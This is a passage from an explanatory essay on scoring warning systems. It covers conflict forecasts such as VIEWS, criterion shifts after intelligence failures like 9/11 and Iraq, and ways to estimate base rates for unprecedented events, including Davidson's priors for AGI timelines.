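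Fourteen of the onsets were in the riskiest tenth of countries. Extending the alert to the riskiest fifth caught four more but added about 120 false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing an onset is at least 30 times as bad as a false alarm. This might be true if an alert leads only to closer monitoring, but not if it leads to an evacuation.

The model is better at identifying fragile countries than at predicting when they will break down, so scoring it year by year understates how well it identifies them. Regime type and infant mortality change slowly, and a country can stay in the riskiest tenth for years. If it collapses in its fifth year there, the yearly score includes four false alarms and one hit. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries that enter the riskiest tenth become unstable within five years, and nearly 70 per cent within ten.

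The test was also easier than a real forecast. The model's weights came from earlier years, but the researchers had chosen its four variables using data up to 2003, which covered most of the test period. Only four of the 21 onsets fell outside that data, and the model placed three of those four in the riskiest fifth.

In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues tested the model over other periods and found that its accuracy peaked in exactly the decade the original researchers had used for their test. It did relatively poorly in more recent years, and the Arab uprisings didn't fully account for the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. Part of the peak may also be due to the original researchers choosing variables that suited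 those years. Either way, a d′ of 1.9 is probably too optimistic for a forecast made today.

### Continuing wars and new ones

Current systems make forecasts much more often and for much smaller areas. The best known is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo runs with Uppsala University. Each month, it uses machine learning to forecast conflict up to three years ahead. ACLED, which collects data on political violence, runs a similar system called CAST. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, CAST predicts the number of violent events in each province for six four-week periods, and ACLED publishes the accuracy of past forecasts. Both systems can predict an amount of violence rather than a yes or no, so users have to decide how much predicted violence warrants an alert.

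These systems can achieve a high AUC mainly by predicting that existing wars will continue. Suppose a forecaster watches 1,000 districts:

| | Violence next month | No violence next month |
|---|---|---|
| Violence this month | 40 | 10 |
| Peace this month | 10 | 940 |

A forecaster who predicts violence only in the 50 districts that are already violent has a hit rate of 0.80, a false alarm rate of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.89. Four in five of these alerts are correct. But the forecaster misses all ten new outbreaks, and the AUC falls to 0.5 if the scorer excludes those 50 districts.

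VIEWS is much more sophisticated than this, but recent research suggests that most of its measurable accuracy comes from data on past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that uses only the pattern of past conflict. Over 36 months it had an AUC of 0.93, and the best combination of VIEWS models, which also uses data on geography, economics and politics, scored only marginally higher. The simpler model scored higher in the first three months of the forecast.

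A model can also have a high AUC when most of its alerts are false. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares a new model, HydraNet, with the 2020 version of VIEWS. For attacks on civilians by governments or organised armed groups, VIEWS had an AUC of 0.90 but an average precision (an estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve) of only 0.14. HydraNet, which also relies only on past violence, had an average precision of 0.16 for these attacks and 0.30 for fighting that involved a state. Such attacks occur in very few places in any month, so both systems are far better than chance, but most of their alerts would still be false at most useful thresholds.

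Lower Brier scores are better, but scores for rare and common events are not comparable. The VIEWS forecasts of attacks on civilians had a Brier score of 0.003, compared with 0.074 for the Canadian analysts. If attacks occurred in 0.3 per cent of cases, someone who gave every case a probability of 0.3 per cent would also score 0.003.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares on the map, but only seven squares reached that level. At least 12 of the 19 were false alarms. The VIEWS forecast closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. A rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted that many deaths in eight squares. This is a single example chosen by ShapeFinder's developers, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

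VIEWS's five highest forecasts of battle deaths for 2026 were for Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, all of which already had armed conflicts. Such forecasts can help an aid agency decide where to send supplies, but they are much less useful to a government that wants warning of a war that hasn't started.

Better algorithms may not help much. *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025) tested three machine learning methods on public data and found that they matched or slightly beat the existing closed systems on the area under the precision-recall curve. When different methods reach similar scores, the limit is more likely to be the data. Language models might add information from news and other text, but tests of them have so far used fairly common events. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), the models predicted whether deaths in a country would rise by more than 30 per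 cent over the following two weeks. Rises that large occurred in 21 per cent of the 310 test cases, so this test doesn't measure how well a language model would detect the start of a war in a peaceful country.

The Task Force's figures are older than those for VIEWS but in one respect more relevant to strategic warning, because Goldstone and colleagues excluded countries with instability already under way, so every hit was a new onset. A scorer could apply the same rule to the newer systems and report new outbreaks separately from continuing wars.

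The fairest tests also use outcomes that nobody knows when the forecasts are made. PRIO describes a recent competition in which teams from 13 research institutions submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before those months had happened. The teams therefore could not choose variables to suit the test years. But in the Task Force's test decade, only about two countries a year became unstable, so it would take many such competitions to learn which model best predicts new wars.

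## How alarm criteria moved after intelligence failures

Thousands of scored warnings show that American tornado forecasters raised their criterion after public criticism. Intelligence agencies may react to criticism in the same way, but they have no comparable record. McClelland suggests that after a well-publicised miss or false alarm, analysts guard against that error and so commit more of the other. His main example is American intelligence, which missed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a year later wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He offers this as speculation, supported mainly by experiments in which people move their criteria when the consequences of errors change.

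Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), describe a pattern they call the beta-shift cycle. Critics attack an agency for a miss, so it lowers its threshold for warnings. The lower threshold produces false alarms and a reputation for crying wolf. The agency then raises the threshold, which makes another miss more likely.

### Two forecasters on one curve

Tetlock and Mellers imagine two equally skilled forecasters who try to tell unstable dictatorships from stable ones. Critics have attacked Forecaster A for false alarms and Forecaster B for misses, so A demands strong evidence before calling a regime unstable, while B demands little.

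The example detector (d′ = 2) can put numbers on this. Suppose that A sets the criterion at 2 and B sets it at 0, and that each judges 100 unstable and 100 stable regimes:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, d′ = 2 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| B, d′ = 2 | 98 | 2 | 50 |
| A, d′ = 2.5 | 67 | 33 | 2 |
| B, d′ = 2.5 | 98 | 2 | 33 |

With a d′ of 2, each forecaster makes 52 errors. If critics punish A for misses until A behaves like B, A will have 48 fewer misses and 48 more false alarms. The punishment gives A a reason to call more regimes unstable but no better way of telling which ones are.

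Better methods would help both people who fear misses and people who fear false alarms. In the last two rows, d′ rises to 2.5 and each forecaster keeps the same likelihood-ratio threshold. A catches 17 more unstable regimes with no more false alarms, and B raises 17 fewer false alarms with no fewer hits.

Moving along the curve can still be worthwhile. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, A's errors are equivalent to 502 false alarms and B's to 70, so critics who pushed A towards B would do some good. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, accept that aligning analysts' thresholds with what their organisation wants can have value. A disaster may also teach leaders that misses are worse than they had thought. The cycle is harmful when the threshold follows the latest criticism instead of a considered view of how bad each kind of error is.

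### The record on 9/11 and Iraq

The 9/11 attacks may not have been a simple miss. The 9/11 Commission, which reported in July 2004, described a surge of threat reports in the summer of 2001. It counted more than 40 items relating to Osama bin Laden in the president's daily briefings between January and September of that year. The agencies had therefore given strategic warning of the threat, but they did not uncover the plot. The commission partly blamed the agencies' failure to share what they knew about two of the hijackers, a problem that a lower alarm threshold would not have fixed.

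The false alarm over Iraq is much clearer. In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical weapons and probably had up to 500 tonnes of them. Most agencies also thought that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. The WMD Commission, a panel appointed by the president, found in its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) that all of this was wrong. The agencies got almost nothing right except the range of Iraq's missiles.

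The timing fits McClelland's suggestion. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), unclassified American assessments were fairly reasonable until the October 2002 estimate. In early 2002 the agencies saw no direct evidence that Iraq still had chemical or biological weapons, although they thought some stocks might remain. But the timing fits political pressure just as well, since the government was preparing for war by October. The WMD Commission found no evidence of such pressure, and the analysts all told it that pressure had never altered their judgements. Their testimony is some evidence against this explanation, though people may not notice pressure or may not want to admit to it.

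The WMD Commission itself attributed the failure to poor evidence and poor analysis. Nearly all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile germ-weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The estimate also included information from another source whom officials already knew to be a fabricator. The president's daily briefings carried many reports on the same subject, which seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source.

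Analysts also misjudged genuine evidence. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies concluded that they were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts asked whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, when they should have asked how much more likely Iraq was to buy them if it was enriching uranium than if it was building rockets. They dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story. If analysts read an indicator as evidence of guilt whatever it shows, its d′ is zero, and changing the criterion cannot raise it.

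### The earlier miss of 1991

The WMD Commission traced these habits to an older failure. In November 1990 the agencies thought that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer to one than almost anyone had expected. The Commission calls this discovery humbling and says it influenced assessments for years. Over time, a reasonable suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons became a presumption, and analysts began to require evidence that it did not have them.

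So the rival account also contains a beta shift, but one caused by 1991 instead of 9/11. The British evidence is more explicit. The Butler Report, an official review from 2004, found that assessments tended "to be coloured by over-reaction to previous errors", as quoted by Global Policy Forum. *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, part of Britain's later Iraq Inquiry, quotes the Butler Report's finding that estimates from 1995 to 1998, years before 9/11, showed signs of a worst-case approach that analysts did not always declare.

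This account also has gaps. The 1991 surprise concerned nuclear weapons, yet the Butler Report praised British nuclear assessments from the later 1990s and found worst-case reasoning in the chemical and biological ones. In 1997, American analysts still saw no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. If the 1991 surprise had only lowered their threshold, they would probably have raised the alarm sooner. It more likely left them with a presumption that made them easily misled by the aluminium tubes and Curveball's stories.

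Some of the change after 1991 was justified. Suppose analysts had thought a nuclear programme would produce visible signs 80 per cent of the time, then learned that Iraq's concealment cut this to 30 per cent. Assume also a 50 per cent chance that Iraq had a programme, and a 5 per cent chance of misleading signs if it had none. If analysts saw no signs, the probability of a programme should then be 42 per cent instead of 17. They would be right to worry more, even if they kept the same probability threshold for an alert.

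The wording of the 2002 estimate is further evidence that analysts misjudged the probabilities and did not simply lower their threshold. They presented Iraq's weapons programmes as largely established, and the CIA's director, George Tenet, called the case a "slam dunk". Analysts who had only lowered their threshold would have said that the evidence was weak but the danger too great to ignore.

The case that some leaders lowered their threshold for action is stronger. Tetlock and Mellers cite a book by the journalist Ron Suskind in which Vice President Dick Cheney treats even a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as too high. By the expected-cost rule, that threshold is right if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A leader can adopt it even if analysts change nothing about how they issue warnings.

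### What data could show a changed criterion

The two failures also involved different people. The CIA's counterterrorism staff and the FBI dealt with the 9/11 plot, while weapons specialists across several agencies assessed Iraq's weapons programs. McClelland thinks these groups later learned opposite lessons. Terrorism analysts concluded that a miss brings far more blame than a false alarm, and the failed attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 reinforced that lesson. Weapons analysts became afraid of exaggerating. The intelligence community as a whole may therefore have had no single criterion that could move.

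Even for a single office, one miss followed by one false alarm is weak evidence that the criterion moved. Suppose an office with the example detector sets its criterion at 2, misses an attack and then lowers the criterion to 0. The chance of the miss was 50 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm on the next quiet case was also 50 per cent, so the chance of both errors was 25 per cent. An office that decides every case by tossing a coin has the same chance of making both errors. The two errors alone therefore give no reason to think that an office changed its criterion rather than that its detector is useless.

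The order of the errors isn't much evidence either. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the example detector under the expected-cost rule produces about 99 false alarms for every miss, so whatever error comes first, the next one will almost certainly be a false alarm.

A proper test would need judgements by the same office on the same kind of question, from before and after the failure. As with the tornado warnings, a changed criterion would move both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but leave d′ the same, while worse discrimination would lower d′. If an office lowered its criterion from 1.645 to 1, a scorer would need about 120 non-events from each period for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise in false alarms, and about 75 events from each period for the same chance of detecting the rise in hits. Wars are too rare to supply 150 events, but missile tests or changes of government might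 be common enough. Comparison with a second office that was not blamed for the failure would help to rule out other causes.

Numerical probabilities would make the test easier, because a scorer could see whether analysts had begun to give alerts at lower probabilities. Words are too vague for this. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, recount how Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would invade Yugoslavia in 1951. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

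Mandel and Tetlock suspect that training which warns only against overconfidence pushes analysts into underconfidence. The Canadian analysts who were too timid between 2005 and 2011 fit this idea, since they were writing after the Iraq failure. But no scored forecasts exist from the same division before 2003, so nobody can say whether that failure made them timid.

### Two ships in the Persian Gulf

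McClelland's other example involves captains who had minutes to decide. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark. The crew had tracked the aircraft but did not think it was hostile, and the ship's radar failed to detect the missiles, which killed 37 sailors. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. McClelland thinks the attack on the Stark probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to fire.

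This pair is better evidence of a changed criterion than 9/11 and Iraq because the same navy made the same kind of decision in the same waters less than 14 months apart. After the attack on the Stark, the navy also deliberately lowered its threshold by revising its rules of engagement to make clearer that captains need not wait for an enemy to fire first.

Even so, the criterion doesn't fully explain the decision to fire. The Navy's investigation found that the Vincennes's own system had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew may have seen what they expected to see. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate nearby, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He also knew what had happened to the Stark, so the ships may have differed as much in how their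 crews read the evidence as in any general readiness to fire.

In these two cases, the false alarm killed nearly eight times as many people as the miss. A captain who expected those outcomes and considered only the number of deaths should fire only if the probability of an attack was above about 89 per cent. Few captains would accept that calculation, because the deaths in a miss are among their own crew, and a missile could sink the whole ship.

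### May 1973 and warnings that may prevent the event

In the spring of 1973 Egypt seemed to be preparing to attack Israel across the Suez Canal. Israeli military intelligence thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered a partial mobilisation anyway. No attack came. In the autumn Egyptian and Syrian forces gathered again, and military intelligence again thought war unlikely. This time Israel did not begin a general call-up of its reserves until the morning of 6 October, hours before both countries attacked.

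Many accounts attribute Israel's slow reaction in October 1973 to the costly false alarm in May. That may be true of the generals and ministers who had ordered the mobilisation. Military intelligence, however, had not raised the alarm in May and appeared to have been right. The outcome seemed to confirm its analysts' assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel. That assumption led them to discount the evidence both times, so their criterion need not have moved at all.

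It is also uncertain whether the May alert was a false alarm. Egypt may have planned an attack and dropped it when Israel mobilised, in which case the alert was a success. It may have postponed the attack for reasons of its own. Or it may never have meant to attack in May, since President Anwar Sadat claimed in his memoirs that the preparations were a deception. In all three cases, a scorer sees an alert with no war.

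A simple example shows how much successful warnings can distort a record. Suppose that enemies plan 20 attacks, and that an office detects 16 of them and raises 8 false alarms in 80 quiet cases. The government responds to every alert, and half of the detected enemies call off their attacks:

| | What the office detected | What the scorer records |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 16 | 8 |
| Misses | 4 | 4 |
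| False alarms | 8 | 16 |
| Correct silences | 72 | 72 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| False alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| d′ | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 33% | 67% |

A warning office looks worse as the government gets better at deterring attacks. If every detected enemy backed down, no alert would be followed by an attack, and the recorded hit rate would be zero. Critics would then count these successful alerts as false alarms and demand a stricter criterion (a higher beta), and the cycle of criterion shifts would make the country less safe.

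The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011) lists such self-defeating predictions among the main barriers to learning in intelligence. Tetlock and Mellers cite the Y2K computer bug, where people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were unnecessary. The office should score claims about present facts, which an alert can't easily change, and also record what the government did after each alert. Scorers could then at least separate alerts that led to a mobilisation from those that everyone ignored.

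### Whether the 2007 Iran estimate was a swing back

In 2005 American agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In a November 2007 estimate they judged with high confidence that it had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. Critics wondered whether analysts who had exaggerated the threat from Iraq were now playing down the one from Iran. The beta-shift cycle predicts such a swing, which also fits McClelland's remark about weapons analysts.

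But the 2007 judgement has held up fairly well. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, with only some activities after that. The US agencies had new intelligence in 2007, and the Iraq failure had led them to check their sources more carefully. Better evidence and checks would have produced the same estimate without a change in criterion.

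Much of the quarrel was about how to define the event. The agencies' definition of a weapons programme excluded the uranium enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian, which many critics thought was the real danger. A reader who counted this enrichment as part of a weapons programme would score the estimate as a miss, while one who used the agencies' definition would not.

### Accuracy scores and the resistance to them

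Tetlock and Mellers, like McClelland, want agencies to state numerical probabilities and score them. They would open the results to Congress and the White House. An agency could compare its record with those of prediction markets and use the scores to test its training and hiring. A critic who seized on one miss would then have to account for a long record of hits and false alarms, which should weaken the pressure to overreact.

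Scoring also separates the probability of an event from the harm of missing it. An ordinary accuracy score penalises forecasts that are too high as much as those that are too low, so analysts who inflated a probability for fear of a terrible miss would lose points. Politicians could still choose a version that counted misses more heavily, but they would have to argue for it in public. Tetlock and Mellers would also invite rival camps to name in advance what would change their minds. People who think China's aims are defensive might agree to cut their confidence from 90 to 75 per cent if its navy became more aggressive than they had predicted.

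Nobody knows how far this would lift the curve. Tetlock and Mellers call the curves in their diagram purely speculative and say it is also unknown how close the agencies already are to the best possible performance. Still, a trial would cost very little compared with a mistaken war, and Mandel told the National Research Council that simple training and feedback had significantly improved Canadian analysts' performance with little disruption to their work.

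Agencies have good reasons to resist having their forecasts scored. If critics will punish any clear error, agencies are safest writing forecasts that no outcome can contradict. The first agency to publish its scores might lose credibility by revealing its mistakes, or find that a prediction market had done better. A detailed review of an error can also expose secret sources.

Agencies officially say that numerical estimates would suggest more precision than they have, and that probabilities make no sense for unique events. Tetlock and Mellers reply that vague words hide uncertainty instead of expressing it, and that an analyst who means anything from 10 to 70 per cent can say so. They take the point about unique events more seriously, because a single outcome can't refute a forecast of 90 per cent, but the forecast can still be scored together with hundreds of others.

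Some resistance comes from confidence in existing methods. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a well-known technique in which analysts compare evidence against several hypotheses. Mandel and Tetlock quote him as writing in 2010 that if an experiment did not exactly match how agencies use the technique, he would be inclined to "ignore it and stick with my common sense judgment". In a later experiment, analysts who had learned and used the technique gave less coherent probabilities than colleagues who had not.

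Politicians may not want the scores either. Few would admit to accepting any chance of missing a radiological bomb in an American city, but ruling out misses entirely means accepting any number of false alarms. Vague estimates let them avoid this choice and blame the agency afterwards for whichever error it makes.

Managers might also game the scores. Tetlock and Mellers recall that managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on rising profits, changed the timing of shipments to make profits rise. An intelligence manager could raise an accuracy score by adding easy questions, which is a good reason to let outsiders choose the questions.

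There are too few wars to measure an office's threshold for warning of war. But leaders who set the threshold in advance could also record the date and reason whenever they change it. After the next failure, anyone with access to those records could check whether the threshold had moved.

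## Estimating the base rate of an event that has never happened

An office that uses the expected-cost rule to set its alarm threshold needs a base rate. It can estimate one for civil wars by counting past cases, but there are no past cases of nuclear war between two nuclear powers. An office that used zero as its base rate would ignore even the strongest evidence.

The base rate of an event that has never happened can be a degree of belief, meaning the probability a well-informed person would give before seeing the current evidence. It can also be borrowed from a reference class, a set of similar events that have happened. Or the warning office can say that it knows only a range, such as 0.1 to 5 per cent a year. Any of these can be used in the formulas, but the event's own record can't confirm that the number was right.

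### Seventy years without the event

Suppose the event could have happened in any of the past 70 years but did not, and that its unknown probability *p* was the same every year. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace began by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each year without the event makes high values of *p* less likely, because the event would probably have happened if *p* were high. After *n* such years, the probability-weighted average of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2).

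The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, on the view that many things are almost certain either to happen or not to. Its estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Laplace's rule is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. The Jeffreys prior is equivalent to adding half a year of each kind.

The "rule of three" gives an upper bound on *p*, the largest annual probability at which 70 years without the event would not be surprising. If surprising means a chance below 5 per cent, the bound is the value at which (1 − *p*)⁷⁰ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/70.

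| Method | Formula | After 70 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/(*n* + 1) | 0.7% a year |
| Laplace's rule | 1/(*n* + 2) | 1.4% a year |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3/*n* | 4.3% a year |

The record rules out high rates much better than low ones. Under Laplace's assumptions, there is a 90 per cent chance that *p* lies between 0.07 and 4.1 per cent, and the upper bound is nearly 60 times the lower.

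The result of Laplace's rule also depends on how the user divides time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One counts a single quiet decade and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other counts ten quiet years and gets 10/21, or 48 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil recommend dividing time ever more finely, which gives a probability of *t*/(*T* + *t*) for an event in the next *t* years after *T* quiet ones. The seismologists would then put the chance at one half. After 70 quiet years, the choice of time unit makes little difference, since the chance for the next decade is 11 per cent counting in decades and 12.5 per cent by the new formula.

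Neither version fixes a worse fault, which is that Laplace's rule gives the event a 50 per cent chance in the very first year.

### Davidson's estimate for human-level AI

Davidson (2021) tried to correct this fault in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule, applied when AI research began in 1956, would have given AGI a 91 per cent chance within ten years, although people already knew then that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

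Davidson treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. The user chooses the probability of success on the first trial, 1/*N*, and a number *v* of "virtual successes", which determines how firmly the user holds that first estimate. After *n* failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is:

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior both set *N* to 2, but *v* is 1 in Laplace's rule and ½ in the Jeffreys prior. Davidson prefers a *v* of 1 or slightly less. If someone starts with an estimate of 1/100 and sees 100 failures, a *v* of 0.1 would cut the estimate to 1/1,100, which he thinks is too large a change, while a *v* of 10 would cut it only to 1/110, which he thinks is too small.

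The first-trial probability matters most. With a *v* of 1, 70 years without the event reduce a first estimate of 1/100 to 1/170, or 0.6 per cent, but reduce a first estimate of 1/1,000 only to 1/1,070. Someone who already thought the event very rare learns almost nothing from its absence, so a very low estimate needs some other argument to support it.

Davidson took his first-trial probability from several reference classes and settled on 1/300 a year, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He then repeated the calculation with other kinds of trial:

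| One trial is | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the most computation used to develop one AI system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The figures are probabilities of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020. Counting researchers raises the estimate because AI has grown faster than most fields, so trials accumulate faster. Davidson assumed growth of 11 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for American research as a whole. Computation was growing faster still. The central figure in the last row also gives half the weight to models that start counting failures only once computers were roughly powerful enough for AGI, which excludes most of the failures.

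To combine these models, Davidson gave each a starting weight and then reduced the weight of those that had given AGI the highest probability of arriving before 2021. He reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Laplace's rule can't include this possibility, because it implies that any event is certain to happen eventually. (The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a variant without this feature, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* describes.) Davidson's overall estimate was 8 per cent by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 per cent.

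### Objections and later use

The main objection, which Davidson makes himself, is that the method ignores evidence of how close researchers are to AGI. It uses only the inputs to research and the fact that nobody has succeeded. He calculated that five more years without AGI, to the end of 2025, would lower his estimate for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. That figure would be the same however much or little AI systems had improved in those years, as long as the numbers of researchers and computers had grown as he assumed. The method therefore gives a starting point, to which an office would have to add the progress of AI systems as separate evidence.

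A second objection, raised in a reader's comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, is that a "first trial" is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability. The chance of success is also unlikely to have been the same in 1957 as decades later. Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. Their yearly probabilities were much lower than the simple model's in the early decades, but within a factor of two after about 50 years. This result assumes that nobody knows how many steps remain, and that both models give the same chance of success in the first century.

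That is a good answer to the point about constant chances, but it doesn't help someone who finds 1/300 meaningless. The number can be restated in a form people can debate. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means an even chance of success within 299 years.

Another comment, on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, argues for an earlier AGI date. If the number of people interested in AI timelines grows exponentially until AGI arrives, most of them will live shortly before its arrival, so a randomly chosen one should expect AGI soon. The argument seems weak because it would also apply to any other growing field, including one whose goal is impossible.

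Others have taken up the approach for problems besides AI. Sevilla and Erdil recommend it over their own formula whenever the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson points out that the rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons. He would start instead from how often all-out war has broken out between the two most powerful countries. If that suggested a 1 in 50 chance of nuclear war in the first year, 70 years without one would reduce the estimate to 1 in 120, or 0.8 per cent.

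### Two reference classes for one event

Any event belongs to many classes, and these can have very different rates. This is the reference class problem.

AGI is a technology that an established scientific field is openly trying to build. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that such fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. He derives two first-trial probabilities from this class, an optimistic 1/50 and a conservative 1/300. The conservative figure is lower partly because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed.

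AGI would also be a development that transforms work and society. Davidson assumes that there have been two of these so far, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which is much faster now than in antiquity. This gives a limit of 1/130 per year, compared with 1/5,000 if the two are averaged over the roughly 10,000 years since farming began.

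The choice of starting rate can greatly change an office's hit rate, even when the office follows the expected-cost rule correctly. Suppose two offices use the example detector (d′ = 2), treat a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and allow for 70 quiet years. The best criterion gives a hit rate of 82 per cent for an office that starts from 1/50 and 17 per cent for one that starts from 1/5,000.

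Data can help settle which class to use for more common events, but not for an event that has never happened, because there are no onsets to test the classes against. In the Political Instability Task Force's test, about 1.7 per cent of stable countries became unstable in a given year. The rate was 7 per cent in the fifth of countries that the model ranked as riskiest and 0.3 per cent in the rest. An analyst covering a country in the safer group should use 0.3 per cent, because the 21 onsets in the test show that the two groups differ in risk.

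Davidson addresses this by using several reference classes and weighting them by relevance. This makes the result less dependent on any one class, but the weights are still a matter of judgement. He thinks someone else's figures could reasonably differ from his by a factor of three or more.

An office can also check its method on many unprecedented events at once. Davidson did something similar. He judged that scientists were trying to build about ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that fewer than one would probably arrive within a decade, so he rejected first-trial probabilities that implied more. A warning office could list 100 disasters that have not happened in 70 years. Laplace's rule implies that about 12 of them will happen in the next decade, while a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies about three. If the events are roughly independent, ten years would be enough to distinguish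 these predictions. The result would show whether the office's method generally overestimates or underestimates probabilities, but not whether it is right about any particular disaster.

### The cost of a wrong base rate

Suppose the same office, with a cost ratio of 100, assumes a base rate of 1 per cent. Its criterion then gives a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16. The table shows the cost per case for three true base rates, with a false alarm costing 1:

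| True base rate | Criterion set for 1% | Best criterion | Never alert | Always alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 0.66 | 10.00 | 0.90 |

If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, the office does worse than one that never alerts, because nearly all of its cost comes from false alarms. If the true rate is 10 per cent, it does worse than one that always alerts, because it misses 16 per cent of events that are now common. So a tenfold error in the base rate, like one in the cost ratio, can make a good detector worse than no detector. Guessing too low is the worse mistake here, since it adds 1.06 to the lowest possible cost, while guessing too high adds 0.10.

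The margin for error is still fairly wide. The criterion set for 1 per cent beats both fixed policies whenever the true rate is between about 0.2 and 5 per cent. All three standard figures for 70 quiet years fall within this range, but a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 gives 0.09 per cent over the same period, which is below it.

An office that has only a range of base rates can still apply the expected-cost rule if it assigns weights to the values in the range. For any given criterion, the expected cost is linear in the base rate, so only the weighted average of the rates matters for a single decision. If the office gives equal weight to 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, the average is 3.7 per cent. With the best criterion for that rate, the office would raise the alarm in 37 per cent of quiet periods.

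Most of that average comes from the highest value, so people who disagree only about the worst case can end up with very different thresholds. This problem shrinks as years pass without the event. After 20 such years, the 10 per cent hypothesis has lost most of its weight, and the average falls to 1.1 per cent.

### What quiet periods can measure

Seventy years without the event leave its base rate uncertain, but they provide 840 months of evidence about warning scores when the event does not occur. To hold its false alarm rate to 5 per cent, a warning office can set its criterion at the score that only 42 of those months exceeded. This estimate of the false alarm rate is less precise than one from 840 independent cases, because high scores come in clusters, and it holds only as long as future quiet months resemble past ones.

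The office can't estimate its hit rate from the same records, because detectors with different values of d′ could produce identical scores in every quiet month. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the office would catch 64 per cent of events if its d′ were 2, 26 per cent if it were 1, and 5 per cent if it were 0.

The office can therefore use a Neyman–Pearson limit on false alarms even when it can't use the expected-cost rule. But it can't show that it is getting the most hits possible within that limit, because that requires likelihood ratios, which depend on how the evidence looks before an event. It has to assume that higher scores point more strongly to the event.

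### ROC curves from simulated collapses

Ecologists have a similar problem with lakes, fisheries and coral reefs that may collapse suddenly even if they never have before. Theory suggests that a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations should become larger (higher variance) and each measurement should resemble the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation). Researchers often look for these trends as early warnings.

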